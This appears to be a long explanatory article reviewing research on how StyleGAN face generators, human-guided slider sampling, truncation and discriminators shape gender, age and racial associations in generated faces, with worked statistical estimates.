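Another 179 people rated how well the faces fitted their words, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). They saw faces from each of the first ten steps and from every tenth step after that, and each image received about 52 ratings. Almost all the improvement came within the first ten steps, by which time people had set each slider once. The faces kept changing after that but generally did not fit any better, as one would expect from a procedure that samples from many suitable faces rather than searching for a single best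 one.

Each image has 52 ratings, so its average score is fairly reliable. But each word has only three chains, so any observation about its final faces rests on three pictures, and more raters can't make up for that. Neighbouring faces in a chain share nine of their ten settings, so 50 steps don't produce 50 independent faces.

With only three pictures per word, patterns can easily appear by chance. If the words had no effect on gender and each final face was equally likely to be a man or a woman, there would be a 25% chance that all three faces for a given word had the same gender. The chance of this happening for at least one of six words would be 1 − 0.75^6, or 82%. By contrast, Van Geert and Jacoby (2024), in *Using Gibbs Sampling with People to characterize perceptual and aesthetic evaluations*, used 50 chains per word in a study of simple patterns that varied only in colour, shape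 and size. They could then check whether two halves of their data agreed, and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.90.

### The trouble with "trustworthy"

GSP captured trustworthiness poorly. Two follow-up experiments with the same six words gave the same result, so the evidence comes from three separate sets of chains and is stronger than an impression from three final faces. Harrison and colleagues attribute the poor result to trustworthiness being a particularly subjective judgement.

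*Individualized models of social judgments and context-dependent representations* (2025) supports their explanation. It describes most of the meaningful variation in trustworthiness judgements as specific to the individual.

Disagreement between people would harm GSP in two ways. First, a chain without any agreement would produce rather average-looking faces, much as truncation does. If five people set a slider completely at random between −2 and +2, their average would typically be only about 0.5 standard deviations from the middle. Second, even if a chain reached a face that some people found very trustworthy, other raters would give it lower scores.

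The sliders may also be part of the problem. Perhaps people do agree on what looks trustworthy, but it depends on a slight change around the eyes or mouth that the ten components can't make. Härkönen and colleagues found that about the first 100 principal components are needed to describe a picture's overall appearance, and that the remaining 412 make subtle but perceptible changes. Ten components therefore leave out a good deal. The sliders could probably produce a smile, since the faces for "fun" tended to have one, but a faint smile and a broad one can make quite different impressions.

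One test would be to have each person complete a whole chain alone, then rate their own faces and each other's. If people found their own "trustworthy" faces convincing but not each other's, the main problem would be disagreement about what looks trustworthy. If they were unhappy even with their own, the sliders would be the more likely cause. Harrison and colleagues used single-person chains to study emotion in speech, but not for faces.

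### Other people and other sliders

The follow-up experiments each changed part of the procedure. All used ten sliders and averaged or otherwise combined five settings per step.

| What changed | Participants | Question | Steps | New raters scored the faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way of combining the five settings | 278 | Six words | 50 | Yes |
| Same, with a more international group | 269 | Six words | 50 | Yes |
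| Choice of components | 167 | "Attractive" only | 30 | Yes |
| Generator trained on paintings | 260 | Six words | 50 | No |
| Separate chains for men and women | 332 | Whom would you like to date? | 30 | No |

The first follow-up replaced the average with the point where the five settings clustered most densely. This should help when people's settings form separate groups, but the ratings showed no benefit. Harrison and colleagues report that the settings mostly formed a single cluster. This makes it less likely that averaging often produced a compromise nobody wanted, although five settings per step are few for detecting two groups.

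The international group was about half Indian and 40% American. Its results are best compared with those of the first follow-up, which combined the settings in the same way but used only US residents. All three American chains for "intelligent" ended with a white man, while the final faces from the international chains included a woman and a man who was not white. Only the international group had a man among its final faces for "attractive". Harrison and colleagues warn against reading too much into these samples, and each comparison rests on only three chains per group. Because so many of the international participants were American, the comparison would also understate any real difference between Indian and American stereotypes.

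For the dating question, participants adjusted the slider to find the person they would most like to date. Men and women worked on separate chains, which mostly ended with faces of the opposite gender. This result is expected, but it is a useful check that two groups who want different things can steer the same generator, with the same sliders, towards visibly different faces.

Harrison and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the ten components. Sparse principal component analysis builds each direction from fewer of the w numbers, and independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions that vary independently of one another. Ordinary principal components did better at first, but the difference was small and seemed to disappear in later steps. Each image received only about four ratings, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

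Despite this result, the choice of method may sometimes matter. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that principal components of StyleGAN2 could be highly entangled and that ICA separated properties better, but the improvement grew as they went from 20 components to 100. Ten components may have been too few for ICA to show much advantage.

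The fourth set of sliders in this experiment used principal components 71 to 80 instead of 1 to 10. The later components barely change what people see, so the sliders could not produce faces that fitted the word as well, even though the word and the participant pool were the same.

In the experiment with paintings, the researchers replaced the usual StyleGAN model with one trained on portraits from the website WikiArt. The resulting faces looked like paintings, and the researchers judged that they still matched the words. Without ratings, nobody can say whether they matched as well as the photographic faces did.

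### What people want and what the sliders allow

If a chain for "youthful" keeps producing women, people may associate youth with women. But Harrison and colleagues also raise the possibility that the sliders offer more young women than young men.

Suppose the sliders can make 100 faces: 40 young women, 10 young men, 10 older women and 40 older men. People care only about age, and a young face is four times as likely to appear in the chain as an older one. The women then have a total weight of 40 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 170 out of 250, so 68% of the faces in the chain are women, even though no participant has preferred a woman to a man of the same age.

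Now suppose the sliders offer 25 faces of each kind, and people ignore age but favour women by 17 to 8. The chain is again 68% women. An auditor who looked only at the proportion of women could not tell the two cases apart.

Comparing faces of the same age would help. In the first case, women make up 80% of the young faces in the chain and 80% of the young faces that the sliders offer. In the second, they make up 68% of the young faces in the chain but only 50% of those that the sliders offer. The auditor therefore needs to know what the sliders produce when nobody is steering them.

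People move one slider at a time and can't pick any of the 100 faces directly, as the example assumes they can. A slider can also change several traits at once, so someone who wants a younger face may have to accept a more feminine one. A later participant can reverse the change in gender only if another slider does so without making the face older again.

The generator may be unable to produce some combinations of features, such as the "masculine child" that Härkönen and colleagues could not produce. If people had this face in mind, the chain would end at a similar face instead, and the result would look like a preference for feminine children or masculine adults. Similarly, people might associate hats with "fun" even if no hats appear in the chains for that word. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), who use AI models as the judges in a related procedure, note in *Probing Perceptual Priors of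 MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* that the chain cannot reach anything missing from the latent space.

The sliders also make a setting two standard deviations from the mean as easy to choose as the mean, although StyleGAN produces such extreme values much less often. The faces in a GSP chain can therefore differ from StyleGAN's random faces even if people have no preference.

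High ratings don't remove the ambiguity. If raters say that a smiling young woman looks "fun", they confirm that her face fits the word, but their ratings don't show whether an older man with the same smile would fit it just as well, or whether the sliders could have produced his face.

Van Geert and Jacoby had a similar problem with their patterns. Patterns that people chose as complex also tended to be ones they chose as pleasant, whereas an earlier study had found the opposite relation. Van Geert and Jacoby suggest that the difference may be due to their choice of patterns, which were all simple and orderly. People may have liked some complexity in these patterns that they would have disliked in a busier picture.

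Changing only the people or only the generator can narrow down why the faces differ. If two groups of people use the same sliders and their chains differ by more than chance, the groups must have steered differently. If similar people get different faces from two generators, the generators must have contributed. Comparing two words is less conclusive. The chains for "youthful" and "serious" might differ in gender only because people steered by age and the generator changed gender along with it.

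Harrison and colleagues recommend treating GSP results as exploratory and testing them in controlled experiments that don't depend on the generator. They also measured part of the generator's contribution directly by asking new participants about the attributes of faces from each stage of the pipeline, including faces in which only the ten components varied.

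## At which stage of StyleGAN's pipeline do the associations appear?

Harrison and colleagues gathered four sets of faces, each a step further from the training data than the last, and had new raters answer the same questions about all of them. Amplification begins at roughly the first set in which an association grows stronger.

| Set | Faces | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 300 | Nothing: a random sample of FFHQ |
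| Random faces | 300 | StyleGAN makes the images |
| Ten-component faces | 300 | Only the ten components behind the sliders vary |
| Guided faces | 108 | People move the sliders to fit a word |

The guided faces come from the 18 chains of the main GSP experiment, three for each word. Each chain supplied six faces: its random starting point and the results after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps.

### Seven questions about 1,008 faces

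Raters classified each person's gender as "male", "female" or "other" and estimated the person's age in years. They also answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to five questions: whether the person was white, smiling, or wearing a hat, formal clothes or glasses. Harrison and colleagues chose gender, age and ethnicity because many people experience bias based on them, and the other features because they are easy to measure and likely to influence what people infer. In this experiment, nobody rated how intelligent or attractive the faces looked.

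The 286 raters, all US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, gave about 79 answers each, or about 3.2 answers for each of the 7,056 combinations of face and question. If raters received these combinations at random, a typical rater would have answered two questions about the same face only two or three times. Judgments of a face's gender and its clothes would therefore mostly have come from different people, which limits the circularity that arises when one rater calls someone a man because of a suit.

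Three answers per face are enough for most visible attributes. If each rater independently gets 10% of the faces wrong, the majority of three is wrong for just under 3%. Faint smiles are harder because raters tend to hesitate over the same faces, so their mistakes are not independent.

### Most of the gaps are already in the photographs

All four sets were fairly evenly split between men and women, with perhaps slightly more women at the later stages. In the training photographs, the average perceived age was close to 30, with men looking somewhat older and women slightly younger. The age gap was wider among StyleGAN's random faces, so it grew before anyone limited the faces to ten components or used a slider. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the model captures the association and exaggerates it to some degree.

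Men were much more likely than women to appear in formal clothes and more likely to wear glasses, while women were more likely to smile. The paper does not claim that these gaps grew through the pipeline. Overall, it concludes that FFHQ already contains significant biases, which carry through the remaining stages.

The paper shows the percentages in charts and doesn't state them in the text, although the raw data are public. Karakas, Dirik and colleagues (2022), in *FairStyle*, supply numbers for two of the gaps. They altered StyleGAN2 to make it produce more balanced sets of faces, and first measured how unbalanced it was by running automatic classifiers on FFHQ and on the model's random outputs. The classifiers labelled 58% of the faces "not male" in both cases. Treating those faces as women, the published shares give these rates:

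| | Women, photographs | Men, photographs | Women, generated | Men, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 62% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Wearing glasses | 14% | 33% | 9% | 36% |

The smiling figures depend on the assumption that gender comes first in the row, although the paper labels it "Smile-Male". Only that order makes the numbers agree with the overall shares of smiling people and of men.

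D for smiling is therefore 0.12 in the photographs and 0.10 in the generated faces, and D for glasses is −0.20 and −0.27. Both gaps run in the direction that the human raters found, and both are already present in the photographs, before StyleGAN2 generates any images. The glasses gap may have grown, but because the published shares are rounded to whole percentages, the growth could be about 3 to 12 points, even before accounting for sampling error. The classifiers were trained on celebrity photographs, so their error rates may differ between men and women.

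Karakas and colleagues don't print how many women and men looked young, but it is possible to estimate this from another of their measures, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero when all combinations of two properties are equally common, and it rises as the split becomes less even. For two unrelated properties, the divergence of the pair is the sum of the separate divergences. Anything above that sum, called mutual information, measures how strongly the properties go together:

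divergence(age and gender) = divergence(age) + divergence(gender) + mutual information

For the FFHQ photographs, this gives 0.246 = 0.091 + 0.015 + 0.140. If women are the younger group, as the human raters found, the result corresponds to roughly nine in ten women looking young, compared with just under half of men. The estimate is rough because the divergences don't quite match the shares reported elsewhere in the paper, but it suggests that gender is linked far more strongly to age than to smiling. For generated faces, the mutual information is 0.152, which is too close to the value for the photographs to firmly support the idea that the link grew.

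The question about white ethnicity mostly concerns over-representation rather than a gap between men and women. Harrison and colleagues think bias in the training data may help explain why so many of the guided faces are white. Assuming a white majority, the divergences that Karakas and colleagues report convert to about 64% white faces in FFHQ and 67% among the generated faces. For Black faces, the shares are about 2.5% and 1.8%. The labels behind these figures came from a model that compares images with written descriptions, so they can't replace human ratings. *Generative Adversarial Registration for Improved Conditional Deformable Templates* (2021) provides a simpler check, in which averages of the FFHQ photographs also skew towards lighter skin.

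The evidence on formal clothes comes only from the human raters. FFHQ portraits show little below the shoulders, so a collar and tie are easy to see but most of a formal dress is outside the picture. Part of the gap between men and women could therefore come from the crop rather than from how they were dressed.

The widening age gap also has more than one possible cause. Training may have strengthened the association, but so could truncation if the researchers applied it to the random faces. They don't give a truncation setting in their description of the experiment. Repeating the comparison with ψ = 1 would remove this uncertainty.

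### How much growth could 300 faces reveal?

If a set contains 150 women and 150 men, and about half of each group shows an attribute, the 95% margin for D is

1.96 × √(0.25/150 + 0.25/150) = 0.113

or about 11 points either way. For a change in D between two sets, the margin is √2 times as large, or 16 points. A true change of exactly 16 points would pass this threshold only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, an auditor would need it to be about 23 points.

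The margin is smaller for rare attributes. At the rates that Karakas and colleagues found for glasses, it is about 9 points for the gap in the photographs and 13 for a change from the photographs to the random faces. With a sample of 300, a gap of 20 points would be easy to detect, but growth of 7 or 8 points would not. For smiling, a gap of 12 points barely exceeds the margin of 11. The experiment was therefore much better suited to finding large gaps than to showing that they had grown.

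The age question has the same problem. If perceived ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the gap between the average perceived ages of men and women is uncertain by 3.4 years, and a change in that gap is uncertain by 4.8 years. A gap that appeared to widen from four years to seven could be due to chance.

With so many comparisons, some apparent growth is also likely by chance. Age and the five yes-or-no questions give six gender gaps, each of which can change at three steps between the four sets, making 18 possible changes. If no gap really changed and the 18 tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one statistically significant result (1 − 0.95^18).

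The tests share sets of faces, so they are not independent. This matters most for the training photographs. If the 300 photographs happened to include several elderly women, the age gap would look too small there and would seem to have grown in every later set. A wider gap at several later stages is therefore weaker evidence of growth than it might appear.

An auditor could easily reduce this error by using FFHQ-Aging, a set of labels for the FFHQ photographs that records gender, ten age groups and the type of glasses. Using these labels for the whole collection would leave almost no sampling error on the training side. For an attribute near 50%, about 3,100 generated faces would then give an 80% chance of detecting growth of 5 points. At 3.2 answers per face for each of the gender and attribute questions, this would take around 20,000 answers, slightly fewer than the original experiment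 collected. The auditor would also have to check that raters agree with the existing labels, since a difference in labelling could look like growth.

### Eighteen faces for each word

The 108 guided faces include 18 random starting points that nobody had steered yet, so they are weaker evidence than 108 steered faces would be. Each word has 18 faces, but people influenced only 15 of them. If steering raised the share of people in formal clothes from 20% to 50%, the share across all 18 of that word's faces would be only 45%.

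Faces from the same chain may also resemble one another. Participants reset all ten sliders between one selected face and the next, but each new setting depends on what the other sliders are doing at the time. If two faces from a chain correlate at ρ for some attribute, six of them carry as much information as

6 / (1 + 5ρ)

independent faces. With ρ = 0.3, this is 2.4, so the three chains for a word are worth about 7 faces instead of 18. The margin for a share near 50% rises from 23 points to about 37. At that size, even a difference between 30% and 60% of faces wearing glasses would be hard to interpret.

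Harrison and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling images. This is reasonable for the first three sets, but it treats guided faces from the same chain as independent. Resampling whole chains would account for their dependence, but three chains allow only ten different samples, which is too few, so a useful interval would require more chains.

Combining the faces for different words can also raise D. Suppose that 70% of the faces for "fun" are women and 80% are smiling, that 30% of the faces for "serious" are women and 20% are smiling, and that women and men smile equally often within each word. In the combined set, 62% of women and 38% of men are smiling, so D is 0.24. An increase in D between the ten-component faces and the guided faces could therefore come from the choice of words, even if the sliders did not strengthen the link between gender and smiling.

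### Could "intelligent" become male without anyone preferring men?

The guided faces for "intelligent" tended to have formal clothes and glasses, while those for "attractive" and "fun" tended to smile. Harrison and colleagues connect these features to the gender gaps. People who move the sliders towards suits and glasses to make a face look intelligent may end up with a man because more men wear them. Steering towards a smile could similarly produce more women for "attractive" and "fun". Age could have the same effect if people find younger faces more attractive and older ones more intelligent. In each case, the final faces could lean towards one gender even if no participant favoured it.

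The argument requires people to care about the attributes themselves, and the guided faces can't show that they care about glasses. According to the classifiers, 20% of StyleGAN2's random faces wear glasses, but 36% of the men do. If participants wanted a man for "intelligent" and ignored glasses, about 36% of the faces would still have them. An auditor would then see a link between intelligence and glasses that came entirely from a preference for men. The same could be true of formal clothes.

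This explanation fits smiling less well. In the random faces, 60% of women smile, compared with 56% of everyone, so a preference for women would barely raise the number of smiles. If the faces for "fun" smile much more often than 60% of the time, people were probably looking for smiles. But because gender and smiling are only weakly linked, a preference for smiles can't add many women either.

The table gives estimates of how far each preference could tilt the results, based on the shares in StyleGAN2's random faces, 58% of which are women. The middle column assumes that a face with the attribute is four times as likely to appear in a chain as one without it, and the last column assumes that only faces with the attribute appear.

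| What people look for | Women's share with a fourfold preference | Women's share if every face has it |
|---|---|---|
| A smile | 61% | 63% |
| Glasses | 46% | 25% |
| Youth (rough estimate) | 70% | 75% |

Even if every face in a chain smiled, the share of women would rise by only about five points, so smiling alone can't explain a strong tendency for "attractive" or "fun" to produce women. Youth could plausibly explain such a tendency for "attractive". Glasses could tilt "intelligent" towards men, but the set would be three-quarters male only if people chose only faces with glasses. Suits and age may also tilt it towards men, though these effects would overlap if the older men are also the ones in suits and glasses.

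"Glasses" may also be too broad a category. Sunglasses count as a "yes" but are unlikely to make someone look intelligent. If most of the men's lead came from sunglasses, the glasses people associate with intelligence would produce a smaller tilt. The FFHQ-Aging labels distinguish sunglasses from ordinary glasses, so it should be possible to check this in the photographs.

The argument also doesn't show that the participants were neutral. *Face and sex or gender* (2019) cites research finding that people judge others' intellectual abilities differently depending on their presumed gender. The participants may have had a preference for one gender as well as for glasses or suits. Separating the two preferences would mean splitting the 18 faces for "intelligent", three of them random, into four groups by gender and glasses, which leaves too few in each.

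The table also relies on the assumption that the sliders offer the same mix of faces as StyleGAN2's random outputs, but they may not. The random starting points of the chains provide the right baseline, because the computer drew their settings evenly from the whole range of each slider, but there are only 18 of them. A few thousand more could be generated without human steering. Raters could then record what share of the women and of the men in them smile, wear glasses or look young, and these shares could replace the ones in the table.

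An anonymous reviewer of Harrison and colleagues' paper doubted that the experiment could reveal much about people's ideas, because both the faces and the sliders depended on the training images. The reviewer asked for chains from a generator trained on different images, and the researchers added an experiment with one trained on WikiArt. They didn't ask the attribute questions about its faces, so it remains unclear whether its gender gaps differ from those in FFHQ and whether the chains changed accordingly. The reviewer also noted that Mechanical Turk workers tend to under-represent Black and Latino Americans, so the many white faces in the chains may partly reflect who was moving the sliders.

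A more direct test would keep the photographic style and change only the association between gender and glasses. The altered StyleGAN2 from Karakas and colleagues produces nearly equal numbers of women with glasses, women without them, men with glasses and men without them. Similar participants could steer both this model and the original towards "intelligent". If the tilt towards men were smaller in the altered model, the original's link between gender and glasses would be a likely cause. If men still dominated, the cause would have to be age, clothes or the participants' own preferences. Before running the chains, the researchers would need to confirm that the faces remain balanced across the sliders, since balance in random outputs doesn't guarantee this.

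An auditor could test whether people associate these attributes with traits without any steering. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues have published average ratings of 34 attributes for 1,004 synthetic faces, based on about 1.3 million judgements. New raters could label which faces are smiling, formally dressed or wearing glasses. The auditor could then measure how each of these features relates to the trait ratings, separately for women and men. This test would use far more than 18 faces, and no search procedure would have already selected them to fit a word.

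## How do training data and sampling settings change the faces?

An auditor can test whether the training photographs are the cause by changing them, training a new generator and counting the faces it produces. Maluleke and colleagues did this with race. They drew three sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were Black and the rest white. On each set they trained a separate StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller training sets. Crowd workers then labelled the perceived race of about 1,000 images from each generator, with three workers per image.

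Each generator reproduced its training mix to within sampling error, and so did one trained on FFHQ. With 1,000 images, the 95% margin for an 80–20 split is about ±2.5 points. The test could have missed a small drift, but it would have detected a shift from 80% to 90%.

*Evaluating a face generator from a human perspective* (Pries, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2022) used far more images: all 70,000 FFHQ photographs and two sets of 100,000 StyleGAN2 faces, one without truncation (ψ = 1) and one with strong truncation (ψ = 0.5). Software, instead of raters, estimated age, gender and race. Without truncation, the generated faces had almost the same age and gender distributions as the photographs, including a small bump at around 40 years. The racial mix was also close.

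| Most likely race, according to the software | FFHQ | ψ = 1 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.8% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Asian | 19.6% | 20.7% | 10.3% |
| Latino Hispanic | 10.6% | 10.6% | 7.4% |
| Black | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 5.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Indian | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The smallest group is an exception. The share of faces classified as Indian fell from 1.8% to 1.0% even without truncation, a drop far too large to be chance with this many images. StyleGAN2 may make fewer faces of the rarest kinds, or the software may classify generated faces a little differently from photographs. The software also found no face in roughly 10% of the photographs and untruncated images. Pries and colleagues suspect that glasses, hats, turned heads and young faces were often the cause, so the missing images are probably not a random sample.

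The two studies give different figures for FFHQ itself. Maluleke's crowd workers labelled 69% of the people white, while the software labelled 58% white. The workers had fewer categories to choose from, so they may have labelled some people white whom the software labelled Latino or Middle Eastern. An auditor who used one figure for the photographs and the other for the generated faces would see a false change of 11 percentage points.

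Both studies counted only how many faces belong to each group, so their results don't rule out amplification of an association.

### Why truncation favours the majority

When StyleGAN2 pulls every face halfway to the average, the share of white faces rises by 20 points and the share of Black faces falls by about 85% of its former value (last column of the table). Pries and colleagues also found that these faces were younger, more often female and more often looking straight at the camera.

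A simplified example shows why lowering ψ makes minority faces rarer. Suppose that one number in the latent space follows a bell curve, and that faces above some cut-off look like members of a minority. At ψ = 0.5, every face moves halfway to the average, so only faces that started at least twice as far from the average as the cut-off stay above it. Rarer groups have a more distant cut-off, where the bell curve thins out quickly, so they lose a larger share of their faces.

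| Minority share at ψ = 1 | At ψ = 0.7 | At ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 4% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

Groups shrink less in real latent spaces than in this model. A group that makes up 5.5% of the faces would shrink to 0.07% at ψ = 0.5 in the model, but Pries and colleagues found 0.8%. Race doesn't lie along a single line in latent space, and some of the 0.8% may be classification errors.

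Maluleke and colleagues found the same pattern with human labels. In faces from the FFHQ model, the share labeled Black fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at ψ = 0.5. To test more settings than crowd workers could label, they trained a classifier on FairFace photographs and generated faces. It matched the workers' answers 84% of the time. They ran it on 10,000 images at each of eleven truncation levels, from ψ = 0 to ψ = 1.

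An error rate of 16% is high for measuring a group that makes up 4% of faces, since wrongly labelling 1% of the other faces as Black would add almost a percentage point. But the classifier's trend agreed with the crowd labels. When the researchers reversed the training mix, so that 80% of the faces were Black, truncation increased the Black share. Truncation therefore increases the share of whichever group is in the majority, whether or not that group is white.

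Maluleke and colleagues suggest balanced training data as a remedy. This should work for mild truncation, as in the first row of the example, but it can't work at ψ = 0, because the generator then makes only one face, and that face will look more like one group than the other.

Neither study measured D at different truncation levels, and truncation may affect D quite differently from how it affects shares. Suppose that 36% of men and 9% of women wear glasses before truncation, and 10% and 1% after it. D shrinks from −0.27 to −0.09, even though men go from being four times as likely as women to wear glasses to ten times as likely. Truncation should also pull men's and women's average ages closer together, so it is a less likely cause of the wider age gap that Harrison and colleagues saw in their random faces.

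People still have a reason to use truncation, because it can improve image quality. In Maluleke's comparisons of image quality, the image made at ψ = 0.5 beat the untruncated one 58.7% of the time. Anyone who tunes the setting for convincing pictures will therefore tend to get a less diverse set of people.

### Which faces does the discriminator score as real?

Training could also change the faces through the discriminator, because the generator learns from its scores. Grissom and colleagues ran StyleGAN3's discriminator on the FFHQ photographs and had 300 raters label the perceived race of people in a sample from the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring images. White people made up 74% of the top group, which included no Black people. Black people were the most common in the bottom group.

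If about 69% of FFHQ is white, as Maluleke's workers judged, 74% in the top group is hardly unusual. The bottom group is more informative because its largest racial group makes up only around 4% of the photographs in FFHQ, and would almost never be the largest among 100 images by chance.

Brightness explains part of the pattern. Scores rose steadily with luminance (how much light an image gives off), and the lowest-scoring images were all dark. The brightest photographs are not especially common in FFHQ, so the discriminator had not simply learned to score typical images highly.

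For a second test, Grissom and colleagues collected about 1,000 faces from Google Images and had crowd workers rate skin tone, hair length, masculinity, femininity and how African, Asian or European each face looked. They then fitted a regression, which predicts the discriminator's score as a weighted sum of these ratings:

score = b₀ + b₁ × (skin tone) + b₂ × (hair length) + …

Each weight estimates how much the score changes with one rating while the others stay the same. Dark skin and long hair had the most negative weights, and looking European or feminine had positive ones. White men with short hair scored highest and Black men with long hair scored lowest. Women's scores differed little, except that Black women scored lower with long hair. Skin tone and perceived race go together, so their weights are hard to separate. The search terms also differed between groups ("locs" for Black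 men, for instance), so the photographs may have differed in style.

If the discriminator marks down dark-skinned faces, it may seem odd that StyleGAN2 reproduced the Black share of its training data. Part of the answer may be that the discriminator keeps learning. Suppose that a kind of face makes up a share p of the photographs and q of the generated images, and the discriminator sees equal numbers of both. An ideal discriminator would give such a face this probability of being real:

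p / (p + q)

If Black people appear in 4% of the photographs but only 2% of the generated images, then in an equal mix of the two, the probability that a Black face comes from a real photograph is 0.04/0.06, or 67%. Training would therefore push the generator to produce more Black faces. This pressure stops only when the shares match and the probability is 50%.

Grissom's results suggest that StyleGAN3's discriminator is some way from ideal. But they come from real photographs scored after training, and the evidence on how often each group appears among generated faces comes from StyleGAN2. Connecting the two would require counting the faces of each group that StyleGAN3 generates. The discriminator's bias might also affect how well the generator draws dark-skinned people, even if it draws the right number of them.

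### Do darker-skinned faces come out worse?

Guo, Zhu and Huang (2022), in *Are GANs Biased?*, asked crowd workers to tell 200 StyleGAN2 faces from 200 FFHQ photographs. Other workers had sorted the faces into lighter and darker skin. Since people sometimes mistake real photographs for fakes, the researchers adjusted for that:

quality = share of generated faces that pass as real / (1 − share of real faces that people call fake)

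For lighter faces in the first condition, 39% of the generated ones and 71% of the real ones passed, so the quality score was 0.39/0.71, or 0.55. A score of 1 would mean that generated faces passed as often as real ones. The researchers then varied the pay and added questions that made workers look more closely.

| Condition | Darker skin | Lighter skin | Significant gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pay, no extra question | 0.40 | 0.55 | Yes |
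| Usual pay, question about eye colour | 0.61 | 0.60 | No |
| Usual pay, question about gender | 0.50 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Triple pay, no extra question | 0.46 | 0.48 | No |
| Triple pay, question about eye colour | 0.48 | 0.53 | No |

Darker faces did worse in four of the five conditions, but the size of the gap depended on what the workers were doing. If careless workers guess "fake" more readily for dark-skinned faces, they could produce much of the gap in the first row. Only 67 of the generated faces were darker, so a few poor images could also affect the result.

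Maluleke and colleagues compared their three generators directly, and the one with more white people in its training data always won by a small margin. This looks like evidence that the generators draw white people better. But the workers also preferred white faces in 55.2% of comparisons between real photographs of Black and white people, and that preference alone can account for the margins. For instance, when the generator with 80% white faces meets the one with 20%, 64% of random pairs set a white face from the first against a Black face from the second, 4% do the reverse, and the other 32% show two faces of the same race. The first generator should therefore win

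0.64 × 55.2% + 0.04 × 44.8% + 0.32 × 50% = 53.1%

of the time, even if all the images are equally good. It actually won 53.9%, with a margin of error of one point. For the other two comparisons, the same calculation gives 51.6%, against observed figures of 52.0% and 51.0%.

The workers may have preferred white faces for reasons other than image quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a study in which 47 participants ranked the faces they found more attractive as better images, even when all the faces were real photographs. Ratings of image quality therefore partly reflect how people judge traits such as attractiveness.

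An experiment by Nightingale and Farid (2022), in which 315 people tried to tell StyleGAN2 faces from real ones, provides stronger evidence of a racial difference. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the answers by race in *AI Hyperrealism*. People judged real white faces to be human 52.2% of the time and real faces of other races 51.3% of the time, so they had no general tendency to find white faces more real. But they judged 69.5% of the generated white faces to be human, compared with 50.5% of the other generated faces.

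This fits a generator that learned from mostly white photographs. In Maluleke's data too, the few best-rated white faces came mainly from the generator trained on the most white people, and the best-rated Black faces from the one trained on the most Black people. But learning to generate white faces well would only explain why they are judged real as often as photographs of real white faces, not why they are judged real more often. Miller and colleagues propose that this happens because the generated faces are unusually average.

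### Are generated faces trusted because they are average?

In another experiment by Nightingale and Farid, 223 people rated 128 faces for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale (summarized in Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026, *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*). The StyleGAN2 faces scored 7.7% higher than the real ones. Near the middle of the scale, that is about a third of a point, as large as the gap in the smiling example.

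Truncation may explain Nightingale and Farid's result, since it moves generated faces toward the average, and people tend to find average faces more familiar, attractive and trustworthy. If so, a sampling setting could raise trait ratings without adding a smile or changing a face's gender. Nightingale and Farid balanced their faces by gender and race, so a different mix of genders or races can't explain the result.

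To test whether generated faces are more average, Miller and colleagues had 610 white Americans rate the white faces from Nightingale and Farid's study. Each person rated the faces on one attribute. They rated the generated faces as more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. The real photographs had been chosen to match the generated ones in pose and expression, so a difference in smiling is unlikely to explain these ratings.

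Ivory and Nightingale, in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (2026), measured averageness from the shape of the face instead. They used 400 FFHQ photographs, 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a newer text-to-image system, with equal numbers of men and women from four racial groups. Software located 478 points on each face, and the researchers calculated how far these were from the same points on the average real face of that gender and race. The StyleGAN2 faces were about half a standard deviation closer to that average than the real faces were.

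The link between averageness and trust was much less consistent. Ivory and Nightingale tested it separately in 24 groups, one for each combination of source, gender and race. More average faces got higher trust ratings in ten groups and lower ones in one (real East Asian men), with no clear trend in the other 13. The link was positive in five of the eight StyleGAN2 groups, three of the Firefly groups and two of the real ones. It was strongest for white StyleGAN2 women, whose trust ratings rose by 0.66 points per standard deviation of averageness.

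These figures give a rough estimate of how much averageness can explain. Across the eight groups, trust rose by an average of 0.29 points per standard deviation of averageness for StyleGAN2 faces and 0.07 for real ones. An increase of half a standard deviation would raise trust by 0.03 to 0.15 points. Nightingale and Farid's gap was about 0.33, so facial shape would account for less than half of it, and possibly only a tenth. Smooth skin or soft lighting, which the 478 facial landmarks don't capture, might add to the effect.

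Averageness also did not explain why generated faces pass as real, since within each source people were no more or less likely to mistake the more average faces for real ones.

Truncation is a doubtful cause, because the Firefly faces were almost exactly as average as the StyleGAN2 ones, and Ivory and Nightingale note that diffusion models like Firefly don't use truncation. Selection may have contributed in both cases. The researchers who assembled the faces removed those with obvious faults, which are more common in faces far from the average, so screening would leave a more average set even without truncation (ψ = 1).

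Results for attractiveness also depend on which real faces are used for comparison. In Sulimani's experiment, 54 people rated faces from the website Generated Photos at 4.58 out of 7 and real faces at 3.55. But the real faces came from a research database of photographs taken under standard conditions, not from the generator's training data. The gap could reflect who sat for the photographs, or which pictures the website used for training. The participants also remembered the generated faces better than the real ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the generated faces were simply more average.

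Truncation is a plausible but unproven contributor to the higher ratings of StyleGAN faces, because none of these studies tested its effect directly. An inexpensive test would be to generate the same 300 faces at ψ = 1, 0.7 and 0.5, using the same random numbers each time, and have separate groups of people rate each version for trustworthiness.

### Filters, scores and guidance in newer generators

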